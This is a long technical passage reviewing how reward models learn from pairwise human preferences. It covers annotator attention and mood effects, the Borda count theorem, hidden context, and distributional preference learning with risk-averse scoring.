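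Expectations are another part of the setting. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked people whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a human, then gave some of them the partner they had not chosen. AI partners received better ratings than human partners mainly from people who had chosen an AI. A language model's empathy ratings of the AI's replies did not differ significantly between people who had chosen an AI and people who had not. But people who choose an AI may have a lasting preference for AI partners, so the result does not isolate the effect of a temporary state.

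### Attention

De Langis and colleagues studied how annotators read by blurring the text on the screen, so that people had to move a mouse over the words to reveal them. In the study, 300 people judged 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three people assigned to each pair. Annotators who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. They also went back and forth between the two responses more often, but returned less often to any section they had already read.

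These are correlations, and a difficult pair could cause both slow reading and disagreement. Each person judged only ten pairs, so we can learn little about tiredness from the study.

Annotators often skipped the later parts of responses, especially in the response they rejected. They may have already decided, or they may have rejected a response without reading its best part. Either way, a serious error or important warning in the final paragraph could have little effect on the data. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators who agreed had read 58% of the words, compared with 57% for those who disagreed. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of careful reading, since both annotators may have missed the same thing.

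Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, expresses the effect of attention as a formula. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one response equal the score difference, Δ. Xing replaces this with

log-odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference that the annotator would perceive after full deliberation, β represents attention, and η represents influences such as position or format. With η at zero and full attention (β = 1), a small difference of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of choosing the better response. If β is only 0.1, a large difference of 4 gives the same 60%. The choices alone cannot distinguish two nearly equal responses from two very different ones whose difference is hard to notice.

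In this model, the number of labels needed to identify the better response is proportional to 1/β², so halving attention means collecting about four times as many. Xing also examined a dataset of perceptual comparisons in which researchers recorded people's response times and gaze. Sensitivity to differences varied sixfold between people, and response times gave information about the size of a difference that was missing from individual choices. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, showed cyclical patterns that no single set of scores could reproduce. Uneven attention could cause such patterns, as could pooling votes from people with different tastes.

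In this formula, inattention lowers β and brings choices closer to an even split when η is zero. The shift under strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would act more like a change in η, favouring consolation whether or not annotators usually prefer it.

### Mood and tiredness

A limited literature search found no experiment that varied annotators' mood or tiredness and then measured which chatbot responses they preferred. The closest evidence comes from self-reports, changes over time, and studies of other kinds of labelling.

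In an interview for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a worker who labelled misogynistic tweets said that on some days they would think "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and choose "non-hate speech". This effect would matter for a reward model because the mood pushes labels in a predictable direction. But the worker's account does not establish how often this happened or how many labels it changed.

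*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports a similar change. Two annotators labelled examples of antithesis, a rhetorical contrast, in research papers. On recent papers, one annotator marked 5.6% of examples as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. A different mood could have caused the increase, but so could a lasting change in the annotator's standards.

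Broukhim and colleagues found no change in average scores over the course of a session, although participants worked faster as they went on. Reading sessions lasted 27 minutes on average and listening sessions 47. The researchers report that no previous work had examined time on task for preference annotation, and they consider sessions of up to an hour viable. However, preferences could change without affecting the average score. If tiredness led participants to rate every consoling response five points higher and every practical one five points lower, the average would stay the same. The study also excluded distressing material, so it could not test the strain hypothesis.

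The examples of declining performance are clearer in factual labelling. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a worker who labelled 200 images, getting almost all of the first 120 or so right before accuracy fell sharply. The researchers chose this worker, who passed only six of ten attention checks, as an extreme case. For preference labelling, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined less over long sessions with its method than with simple choices, but only five annotators used each method. Neither result indicates that tired people prefer a different kind of response.

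Exposure to disturbing content may not shift everyone's judgements in the same direction either. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people who had witnessed toxic content online had 22% lower odds of rating a new comment as toxic, while people who had been targets of it had 48% higher odds. These are correlations, and participants reported their past experiences after labelling, so the comments could have influenced what they reported.

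*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) uses a simulation to test a system that decides which annotator should label each item based on mood, tiredness and past accuracy. Mortágua generated the annotators by computer and assumed that their accuracy rose by 6% for each point on a ten-point mood scale, which is half of a 12% productivity gain from research on happiness in other kinds of work. In the simulation, tiredness began after 50 labels and reduced performance by 2% or 4%, depending on the version. The system made fewer labelling errors when it took mood and tiredness into account, but this shows only that the information is useful if the assumed effects are real.

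### An experiment that could settle it

To test the strain hypothesis, researchers could prepare a set of comparisons between consoling and practical responses to emotional prompts, with some neutral comparisons as controls. Annotators would judge these test pairs in several sessions on different days, with the position of the responses randomised. As in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they would not see their earlier choices. Before the test pairs, each annotator would spend an hour on one of four activities, in an order randomised separately for each person:

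- comparing responses to distressing prompts
- labelling distressing material for a safety filter
- comparing responses to neutral prompts
- resting

The difference between the two kinds of comparison work would measure the effect of direct exposure, since both involve an hour of the same task. Safety labelling would test for carry-over, but adding a neutral labelling task would help separate the effect of the content from the effect of switching tasks. The difference between neutral comparisons and rest would show the effect of tiredness. Because everyone would do every activity, lasting differences between people could not explain the results. Repeating some test pairs within a session and others on different days would show how much people's answers vary without a change of activity.

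The researchers would need to record when each comparison started and finished. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly logged the time that seven annotators spent on each of 60 pairs of stories and plotted it to look for fatigue. Annotators could also report their mood and tiredness, preferably after the test pairs so that the questions did not influence their choices.

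A fall in test-retest agreement would not confirm the hypothesis, because inattention could also cause it. The researchers should therefore include pairs in which consolation usually wins and pairs in which it usually loses. The table gives hypothetical percentages of annotators choosing consolation, assuming that inattentive annotators answer a quarter of the comparisons at random and that strain adds 15 points.

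| Type of pair | Rested | Inattentive | Strained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolation usually wins | 70% | 65% | 85% |
| Consolation usually loses | 30% | 35% | 45% |

Inattention moves both percentages closer to 50%, while the proposed shift raises both. When consolation usually loses, both effects raise the percentage, so researchers who tested only such pairs could mistake one for the other.

By a standard calculation, the study would need about 175 independent answers per activity to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 15 percentage points when preferences are split about evenly. Detecting a five-point shift would take about 1,570 answers per activity. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the study would need many annotators and probably more answers than this.

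This experiment would estimate the size of the shift, but researchers would need annotation companies' records to estimate how many real labels it affects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest reconstructing sessions from timestamps and estimating exposure from the share of sensitive prompts in an annotator's recent work. These records could be misleading if a company changed its instructions or the models being compared at the same time as annotators' exposure changed. A company could reduce this problem by randomising when annotators receive distressing work that it has already scheduled. This would add no distressing material, unlike experiments that deliberately induce stress, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

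## What does an ordinary reward model learn when context is hidden?

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score. If people disagree about a response, or one person judges it differently on different days, that score has to be a compromise. Under idealised conditions, the scores rank responses exactly by their Borda count, which depends on how often people prefer a response, regardless of how strongly.

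### The Borda count theorem

The count takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan and colleagues define the Borda count of an option a as

BC(a) = (1/N) × Σ p(a,b)

where N is the number of options and p(a,b) is the chance that a beats b in the pooled data. The sum runs over all the options, including a itself, which counts as a 50% win. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The theorem has three conditions:

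- The developers have unlimited comparisons, so the shares in the data equal the true probabilities.
- They sample pairs uniformly, so every pair of options comes up equally often.
- The score function is unrestricted, so the model can give any option any score without affecting the rest.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Raising an option's score lowers the training penalty on the comparisons it won and raises the penalty on those it lost. These effects balance when the number of wins the model predicts for the option equals the number it actually had:

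Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a,c)

Here σ is the logistic function and both sums run over every option c. The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by N. The left-hand side increases with r(a), because a higher score raises the predicted chance of beating each opponent. An option with more actual wins must therefore have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. The theorem doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to hidden context. It still holds when developers add a small penalty on large scores, a common adjustment to training. They need the penalty when one option wins every comparison, because its best-fitting score would otherwise be infinite.

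### The college grant in numbers

In the college-admissions example, suppose that reading about the Pell Grant costs each high-income student (80% of users) 1 unit of utility, compared with a response that leaves it out, and gains each low-income student (20%) 20 units. The expected utility of including the information is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

The response that includes it still wins only 20% of comparisons. Its Borda count is (0.2 + 0.5)/2, or 0.35.

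| | Includes the grant | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | +3.2 | 0 |
| Comparisons won | 20% | 80% |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The fitted score difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in favour of leaving the grant out. Reinforcement learning can magnify the effect of this difference. With a KL penalty of strength 1, a chatbot that began by mentioning the grant half the time would, at the optimum, mention it 20% of the time. With a strength of 0.1, the odds against mentioning it would be 4^10, or about a million to one.

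Now suppose that every comparison comes from one student, who is in a hurry 80% of the time. Including the grant makes a response worth 1 unit less to her when she is hurried and 20 units more when she has time. The response that includes the grant again wins 20% of comparisons, and its Borda count is again 0.35. The fitted reward model is therefore the same as before, just as lasting traits and passing moods produced the same model in the job example.

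The case for maximising expected utility is stronger for the single student than for the population. Over ten typical visits she would lose 8 units and gain 40, so her own gains outweigh her own losses. In the population, high-income students lose utility so that others can gain it, and the figure of +3.2 is meaningful only if a unit is worth the same to everyone.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) discuss two readings of a preference probability in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*. Descriptively, it can be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response. They argue that, normatively, it should be the probability that a single decision maker assigns to preferring that response. The same number can represent either, but a 20% share of users who need the grant differs from one decision maker's 20% confidence.

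A third possibility is that hurry stops the student from noticing that the information is useful. The information would then be worth 20 units on every visit, and 80% of her answers would be mistakes. The comparisons would still be the same.

### When pooling is harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by expected utility if hidden context shifts each option's utility from its average by an independent draw from the same distribution. The distribution must also meet a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform noise both satisfy. An option with a higher average utility then has a better chance against every rival, so it also has a higher Borda count.

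Random slips that are equally likely to help or hurt any response meet this condition. The grant example does not, because the utility of including the grant deviates from its average by −4.2 for high-income students and +16.8 for low-income ones, while the utility of leaving it out does not vary. The strain hypothesis would also violate the condition, because strain would raise the value of consoling responses in particular.

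Pooling also does no harm when everyone agrees. If response a has higher utility than response b for every value of z, then a beats everything that b beats, so its Borda count is higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies this to utilities with two parts, one that varies between users and a safety penalty that they share. When the penalty is large enough to decide a comparison for every user, the pooled model gets that comparison right, even if the users disagree about everything else.

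### What comparisons cannot reveal

A better algorithm could not fully solve the problem using the same data. Suppose the grant information were worth 2 units to low-income students instead of 20. The expected utility of including it would fall to −0.4, so leaving it out would be better, but every student would make the same choices as before. Any method that uses only the choices must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

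Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method using only comparisons with hidden context can recover the ranking by expected utility in every case. Their proof uses two populations in which one option is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, the other option is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of +1. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. In both populations, half the people prefer each option, so collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations.

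This proof assumes that people always choose the option they value more. If their choices are noisy, stronger preferences produce more consistent answers, so the data contain some information about strength. But that information fades quickly as preferences get stronger. If each student follows a Bradley-Terry model, the response that includes the grant wins 41.5% of pooled comparisons when the grant is worth 20 units to low-income students, and 40.6% when it is worth only 3. The expected utility falls from +3.2 to −0.2, but the win rate falls by only 0.9 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues report that an exact tie can always be constructed unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the difference in utility, which they do not in the Bradley-Terry model.

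### Underweighting strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues also derive an identity that shows what happens to strong preferences:

BC(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a,z))]

F_z converts a utility into a percentile, which is the share of options that are worse for someone with hidden context z, counting ties as half. The Borda count averages these percentiles, whereas expected utility averages the utilities themselves. With two options, the better one is at 0.75 and the worse one at 0.25. Including the grant is better for the 20% who are low-income students and worse for the other 80%, so its Borda count is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35, whether low-income students gain 20 units of utility or 2.

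A simulation in the same paper shows how much this can matter. Each option is a number a from 0 to 1. If a is below 0.8, the option's utility is a. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is either 2a or zero, with equal probability. The expected utility is always a, so option 1 is best. But by Borda count, an option just below 0.8 scores about 0.90 and option 1 scores only 0.55, because half the time option 1 is among the worst available. Ordinary preference learning produced scores that closely followed the Borda count.

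With many options, the Borda count can indirectly reflect how strongly people prefer a response, because a response that someone values highly tends to beat more alternatives. Suppose the chatbot has 100 possible responses. Adding the grant information to one of them moves it from the 50th percentile to the 45th for high-income students, and from the 50th to the 99th for low-income students. Its Borda count rises by 0.058, so the reward model favours including the information. The original result therefore depends partly on there being only two options. Percentiles still understate extreme preferences, because a response that already ranks first can't rank any higher, however much someone values it.

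The Borda count's insensitivity to the strength of preferences can protect the majority. Suppose that 1% of annotators value replies that insult a rival political party at 500 units, while the other 99% lose 2 units from each insult. The expected utility of insulting is +3.0, nearly the same as for the grant, and a chatbot trained to maximise it would insult people. The Borda count would rank insults lower because 99% of annotators prefer replies without them. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary preference learning gives too little weight to the students who need the grant, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

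Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note the classic complaint that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones. The grant example doesn't fit this description well. Low-income students have good reason to object to the omission, but it wins because the Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are only two options. The rule can select a compromise only if one is among the options.

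The argument for protection is weaker when the hidden context is one person's changing state. A hurried student doesn't need protection from the preferences she has on a quieter day. Flattening could still help if she expressed the extreme preference in a state such as anger, when she makes judgements she would later reject.

### When the majority's favourite loses

A reward model can get the ranking wrong even when the majority prefers the option with higher expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give such a case, which differs from the grant example, where a majority outvotes a minority with more at stake. Suppose a chatbot can give a detailed answer, a summary or a generic reply, with the following utilities.

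| Share of people | Detailed | Summary | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The detailed answer beats each alternative in 60% of comparisons and has the highest expected utility. But the summary has the highest Borda count because it beats the generic reply 90% of the time. The Borda rule can pass over an option that would beat every other option head-to-head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the rule's known failures.

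Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons shows where the error comes from.

| Comparison | Actual wins for the first option | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed against summary | 60% | 46% |
| Detailed against generic | 60% | 74% |
| Summary against generic | 90% | 76% |

The predictions for the detailed answer add up to the correct total, 120%, as the proof requires, but each prediction is wrong by 14 percentage points. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

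Developers can unintentionally change the outcome by reducing several annotators' judgements of a pair to a majority verdict before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this. Taking the majority verdict replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The detailed answer then comes first because it wins both of its contests. In the grant example, the same step would turn an 80% preference for leaving the information out into a unanimous one.

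### The incentive to misreport

People can sometimes get a better result under the Borda rule by lying about their preferences, a well-documented weakness that Borda himself had to contend with. In the example above, the summary wins even though 60% of people want the detailed answer. If just over a sixth of that 60% claimed to prefer the generic reply to the summary, the summary's win rate against the generic reply would fall below 80%. The summary's Borda count would then drop below 0.57, and the detailed answer would come first.

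The lie raises expected utility here, from 2.8 to 6.0, but any other group could use the same tactic for its own ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic reporting among the problems of reward learning when preferences differ.

The theory does not show that annotators do this. They would need to care about the finished chatbot, have some idea of how others will answer, and be numerous enough to shift the totals. Paid annotators who see a few hundred pairs may meet none of these conditions, while users who rate a product they rely on, or an organised campaign, might meet all of them. The incentive disappears when there are only two options, because voting for the response you prefer is then always the best tactic. Asking people how strongly they feel would not remove it, because they could exaggerate.

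### Which pairs people compare

Real datasets rarely meet the theorem's second condition. Developers usually generate candidate responses from a language model, so common kinds of response appear in more comparisons. Halpern and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the reward model still ranks responses by Borda count, but the count now measures the chance that a response is preferred to a random draw from that distribution.

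In the three-response example, the summary ranks above the detailed answer only if generic replies make up more than a quarter of the candidates. Under uniform sampling they make up a third, so the summary ranks higher. If a newer model wrote fewer generic replies, the ranking could reverse without anyone's preferences changing.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. If the responses were two paraphrases of the detailed answer, two of the summary and one generic reply, generic replies would make up 20% of them and the detailed answer would rank first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. It keeps the scores stable when developers add near-duplicates, but developers first have to choose how to measure similarity.

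Other datasets pair responses in ways that no single distribution of candidates can describe, for example by always comparing a new model's response with an old model's. The Borda theorem does not apply to them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show more generally that the fitted model is the Bradley-Terry model closest in KL divergence to the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it.

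The weights can determine the ranking. If annotators compare the detailed answer and the summary only with the generic reply, the summary scores higher than the detailed answer, and the model predicts that it would beat the detailed answer 86% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If they instead compare the detailed answer with each of the other two, but never compare the summary with the generic reply, the detailed answer comes first and the other two tie, even though the summary would beat the generic reply 90% of the time.

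Pukdee and colleagues also identify when a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. One sufficient condition is that, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are independent of each other. Developers can meet this condition by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. The fitted score then measures how much more likely the strong model is to write a response than the weak model is. However, data built this way no longer contain any human disagreement about the responses.

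### One network for every response

The third condition, an unrestricted score function, also fails in practice because a reward model uses the same parameters to score every response to every prompt. Liu and colleagues note that standard ranking theory concerns a fixed collection of items, whereas RLHF compares newly written responses, so the model has to score text that no annotator has judged. Formenti and colleagues add that the data do not directly constrain the model's predictions outside the region the comparisons cover.

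Shared parameters can even make a reward model reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose the model's only input is length. Everyone prefers a 200-word reply to a 210-word version with padding, and prefers both to a 100-word reply. The longer reply wins two of the three comparisons, and the length gaps in those two are much larger than in the third, so the fitted model rewards length and ranks the padded reply first. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and colleagues that this failure can happen whenever scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, for a broad family of training losses that includes the Bradley-Terry loss. Later work extended the result to richer models.

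Actual reward models have far more information than this. LLaMA 7B, for example, represents a response with 4,096 numbers. The proof shows that unanimity can fail but doesn't estimate how often. The reassuring result about shared safety preferences therefore depends on an assumption that real models only approximate.

Generalising across prompts can also help, because a prompt may contain clues to the hidden context. In HH-RLHF, most prompts in the helpfulness half are innocent requests, while people wrote most of those in the harmlessness half to provoke bad behaviour. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on this dataset, the models distinguished the two kinds of prompt and learned to score responses to each by the appropriate standard.

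The researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the comparisons according to the opposite objective, so that the prompt no longer gave the objective away. When GPT-3.5 followed the same objective as the original human labels, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which the researchers describe as similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators in the original project. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the text reveals little about the hidden context. Other text may reveal more. A question about paying for college might partly reveal a student's income, and a short, badly punctuated message may show that she is in a hurry, though her hurry may also leave no trace.

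### Can developers recover the average?

Liu and colleagues argue that statisticians must first decide whether to estimate average utility, the utility of a subgroup or an individual, or some robust combination. In much of the theory from 2025 and 2026, the target is average utility, and the question is how close developers can get to it.

One approach accepts the limits of anonymous comparisons and minimises the worst possible loss. Gölz and colleagues, as reported by Halpern and colleagues, study distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the chosen policy, in the worst case consistent with the data. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, ordinary reward learning without a KL penalty has a distortion of at least about η, which may grow as fast as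 η². With one comparison per annotator, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves that optimum. Instead of scoring responses, it looks for a policy whose responses no other policy can beat on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) advocates the same idea, which voting theory calls the maximal lottery. In the three-response example, a chatbot trained this way would always give the detailed answer. In the grant example, it would always leave the grant out, since that response wins 80% of comparisons, so the better worst-case guarantee would not help the low-income students.

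Another approach is to make stronger assumptions about people's preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also aims to estimate mean utility from one comparison per user. It focuses on utilities that are a weighted sum of known features and tries to find the direction of the average weights. Because of the impossibility result, a method like this can succeed only for populations that satisfy its assumptions.

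Developers could also collect more comparisons from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under certain structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the mixture of preference types in a population. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each user must repeat the same comparison. One answer from each of many users reveals the average choice probability, but repeated answers are needed to learn about each user's own probability, and so how strong that user's preference is.

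Estimating each user's utility difference within its permitted range and averaging the results is biased, because estimates for people with very strong preferences can only be too low. One of Aiyer and Shao's corrections uses the sums H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, with H_0 = 0. If a response wins W of d repeated comparisons, the estimated difference is H_W − H_(d−W), divided by a constant for how sharply people choose. Four wins out of five give 1.08, and five out of five give 2.28 instead of infinity. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows.

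As a result, the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking must detect. Shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the number of repeats needed, whereas it multiplies the obvious method's requirement by a hundred. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth. Existing datasets may still contain too few repeats. An early Chatbot Arena dataset contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user, and those votes were not repeats of one comparison.

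The method depends on people sometimes contradicting themselves. If a low-income student's choices followed a Bradley-Terry model with a utility difference of 20, the student would reject the grant information about once in 485 million comparisons, so a few repeats could not distinguish a difference of 20 from one of 10. Aiyer and Shao avoid this by limiting utilities to between 0 and 1. They also assume that utilities stay fixed and that repeated answers are independent, which would not hold if people remembered their earlier choice or if the hurried student had more time when asked again.

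Response times might reveal the strength of a preference without any repeats. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which people accumulate evidence until it reaches a boundary, then choose. Evidence reaches the boundary sooner when a preference is strong, so the method treats quick answers as signs of stronger preferences. It is designed for annotators who each appear only once, but it assumes that they are all equally cautious and so share the same boundary. Someone in a hurry would probably settle for less evidence. If so, the method would treat the student's quick rejections of the grant information as strong preferences, even though they are her weakest.

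## Does predicting a spread of scores solve the problem?

Predicting a spread of scores solves part of the problem. It can reveal which responses people disagree about, and developers can use it to make a chatbot more cautious. But the spread does not show what a particular user wants, and the usual method of calculating it ignores that the same person judges both responses in a comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which a reward model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each response. This distribution is meant to match how the utility u(a,z) varies with the hidden context z. Developers can train a DPL model on the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model, changing only the final layer and the training penalty.

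### Two ways to represent the spread

The mean-and-variance version has two outputs for each response, a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which together define a normal distribution. To predict a comparison, the model treats the two scores as independent draws. The difference between them then has a mean of μ(a) − μ(b) and a variance of σ(a)² + σ(b)². When an annotator prefers a to b, the penalty is

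−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model gives a a 76% chance of winning. If both standard deviations are 3, the chance is 59%. The wider spread raises the penalty when annotators choose a, from 0.27 to 0.52, but lowers it when they choose b, from 1.43 to 0.90. Widening the spread therefore pays off when annotators often go against the predicted ranking.

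A single pair can't reveal the spread, because a 60/40 split could also mean that the two means are close together. The model needs to see how a response does against several others. In the earlier example, the detailed answer won 60% of comparisons against either rival, and no set of three single scores could reproduce the results. A mean-and-variance model can come within a percentage point of all three win rates:

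| Response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 26.2 | 100 |
| Summary | 1.8 | 1 |
| Generic | 0 | 1 |

The detailed answer's predicted spread is so wide that its chance of being preferred hardly depends on which answer it is compared with. Its mean is also the highest, which matches the ranking by expected utility, whereas the ordinary reward model ranked the summary first. But the predicted spread is about a hundred times the summary's, while the true standard deviation of the detailed answer's utility is 4.9, only about eight times the summary's.

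The categorical version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Unlike a normal distribution, it can have two peaks, as when some people love a response and others hate it. When an annotator prefers a to b, the penalty is

−log Σ p(u|a) × p(v|b) × w(u,v)

where u is a possible score for a, v is a possible score for b, and the sum covers all 100 combinations. The weight w is 1 if u is higher, 0 if v is higher and 1/2 if they are equal. The researchers also rewarded the model slightly for spreading out its probabilities, which stabilised training. Some of the spread in this version may therefore come from the training method instead of the annotators.

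### How much the text explains

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r-squared (r²), a standard statistic from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²])

Var[μ(a)] is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and E[σ(a)²] is the average variance within each response's score distribution. An r² of 1 would mean the visible text explains all the variation in scores, while an r² of 0.5 would mean hidden context accounts for half of it.

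In the simulation from the previous section, hidden context affects only the options from 0.8 upwards, and DPL correctly gave those options wide distributions. Although they make up only a fifth of the options, hidden context changes their utility so much that the true r² is just 0.34.

This spread differs from the uncertainty caused by too little data. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A. The standard error of the estimated share is about 15 percentage points with ten answers and 0.5 points with 10,000. More data makes the developers surer of the 60/40 split but doesn't remove it. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend DPL to represent only this disagreement, so its distributions need not narrow to single scores even with unlimited data.

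Some reward models output a distribution for a different purpose. In *Z-Reward* (2026), which concerns text-to-image systems, the distribution represents the model's own uncertainty between neighbouring scores rather than the observed spread of annotators' opinions.

### The 2023 experiments

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, now an old and small language model, on the relabelled HH-RLHF data, in which the prompt did not reveal whether a label reflected helpfulness or harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower r² on the combined data revealed that something was missing from it, even though DPL had no information about which objective applied to which label.

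The categorical model showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. But its value for harmlessness alone, 0.53, equals the mean-and-variance model's value for the combined data. Developers therefore can't tell from an r² of 0.53 alone how much hidden context a dataset contains, and they should compare only values from the same version of the model.

The researchers then examined whether the spread could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of responses, each with a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, which is how often the model gave the higher score to the response that annotators had chosen as more helpful.

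The risk-averse method replaces the mean score with the 0.01 quantile, the score that a response has a 99% chance of exceeding. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is μ − 2.33σ. If a harmful response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, its risk-averse score is −1.5. A safe response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

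| Reward model | Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
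| Categorical, by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Risk-averse scoring cut the categorical model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4%. The standard model's 25.1% is a fairer baseline, because the categorical model did worse than the standard one when it used its mean. Over that baseline, the improvement is 22 of the 187 pairs, with a loss of two points in helpfulness accuracy. The mean-and-variance model improved on the standard one by only nine pairs, which could be chance. The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these scores, so the results don't show how one would behave.

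### When caution is the wrong response

Risk-averse scoring suited this task because z was the objective being judged, either helpfulness or harmlessness, and developers want a chatbot to avoid responses that do badly on either. A harmful response may score well for helpfulness but badly for harmlessness, and a low quantile gives most weight to the worse score.

In the college-admissions example, the same rule would hurt the students who need the grant. Even if every student's utility were known exactly, the 0.01 quantile would be −1 for including the grant information, which is its value to high-income students, and 0 for leaving it out. Risk-averse scoring would therefore leave it out, as the ordinary reward model did. DPL also could not learn these utilities, because they cannot be determined from choices alone.

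Risk-averse scoring can also favour bland responses. The generic reply would beat both the summary and the detailed answer on the 0.01 quantile of the true utilities, because nobody values it below 2. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a simulation in which ordinary preference learning gives a similar result. Two annotators like their coffee at different temperatures, and a model trained on their pooled choices selects lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. Risk-averse scoring would also select lukewarm coffee if each annotator found it disappointing but found the other's favourite undrinkable.

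In the coffee simulation, the researchers fitted a model that allowed for two preference distributions, and it separated the two annotators' tastes without a record of who made each choice. The same approach failed in a larger experiment.

### Different causes, same spread

A wide spread shows that judgements of a response vary, but it doesn't identify which judgement applies to the current user. In the job example, lasting traits and passing moods produce the same pooled comparisons. DPL's loss doesn't depend on who gave an answer or when, so DPL would learn the same distributions in both cases. The chatbot would still rank the responses the same way for every user and every mood.

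Careless answers can widen the spread too. Suppose everyone agrees that one response is better, but 10% of annotators choose at random. Half of those random choices will be wrong, which produces a 95/5 split. The split would be the same if 5% of annotators sincerely preferred the other response.

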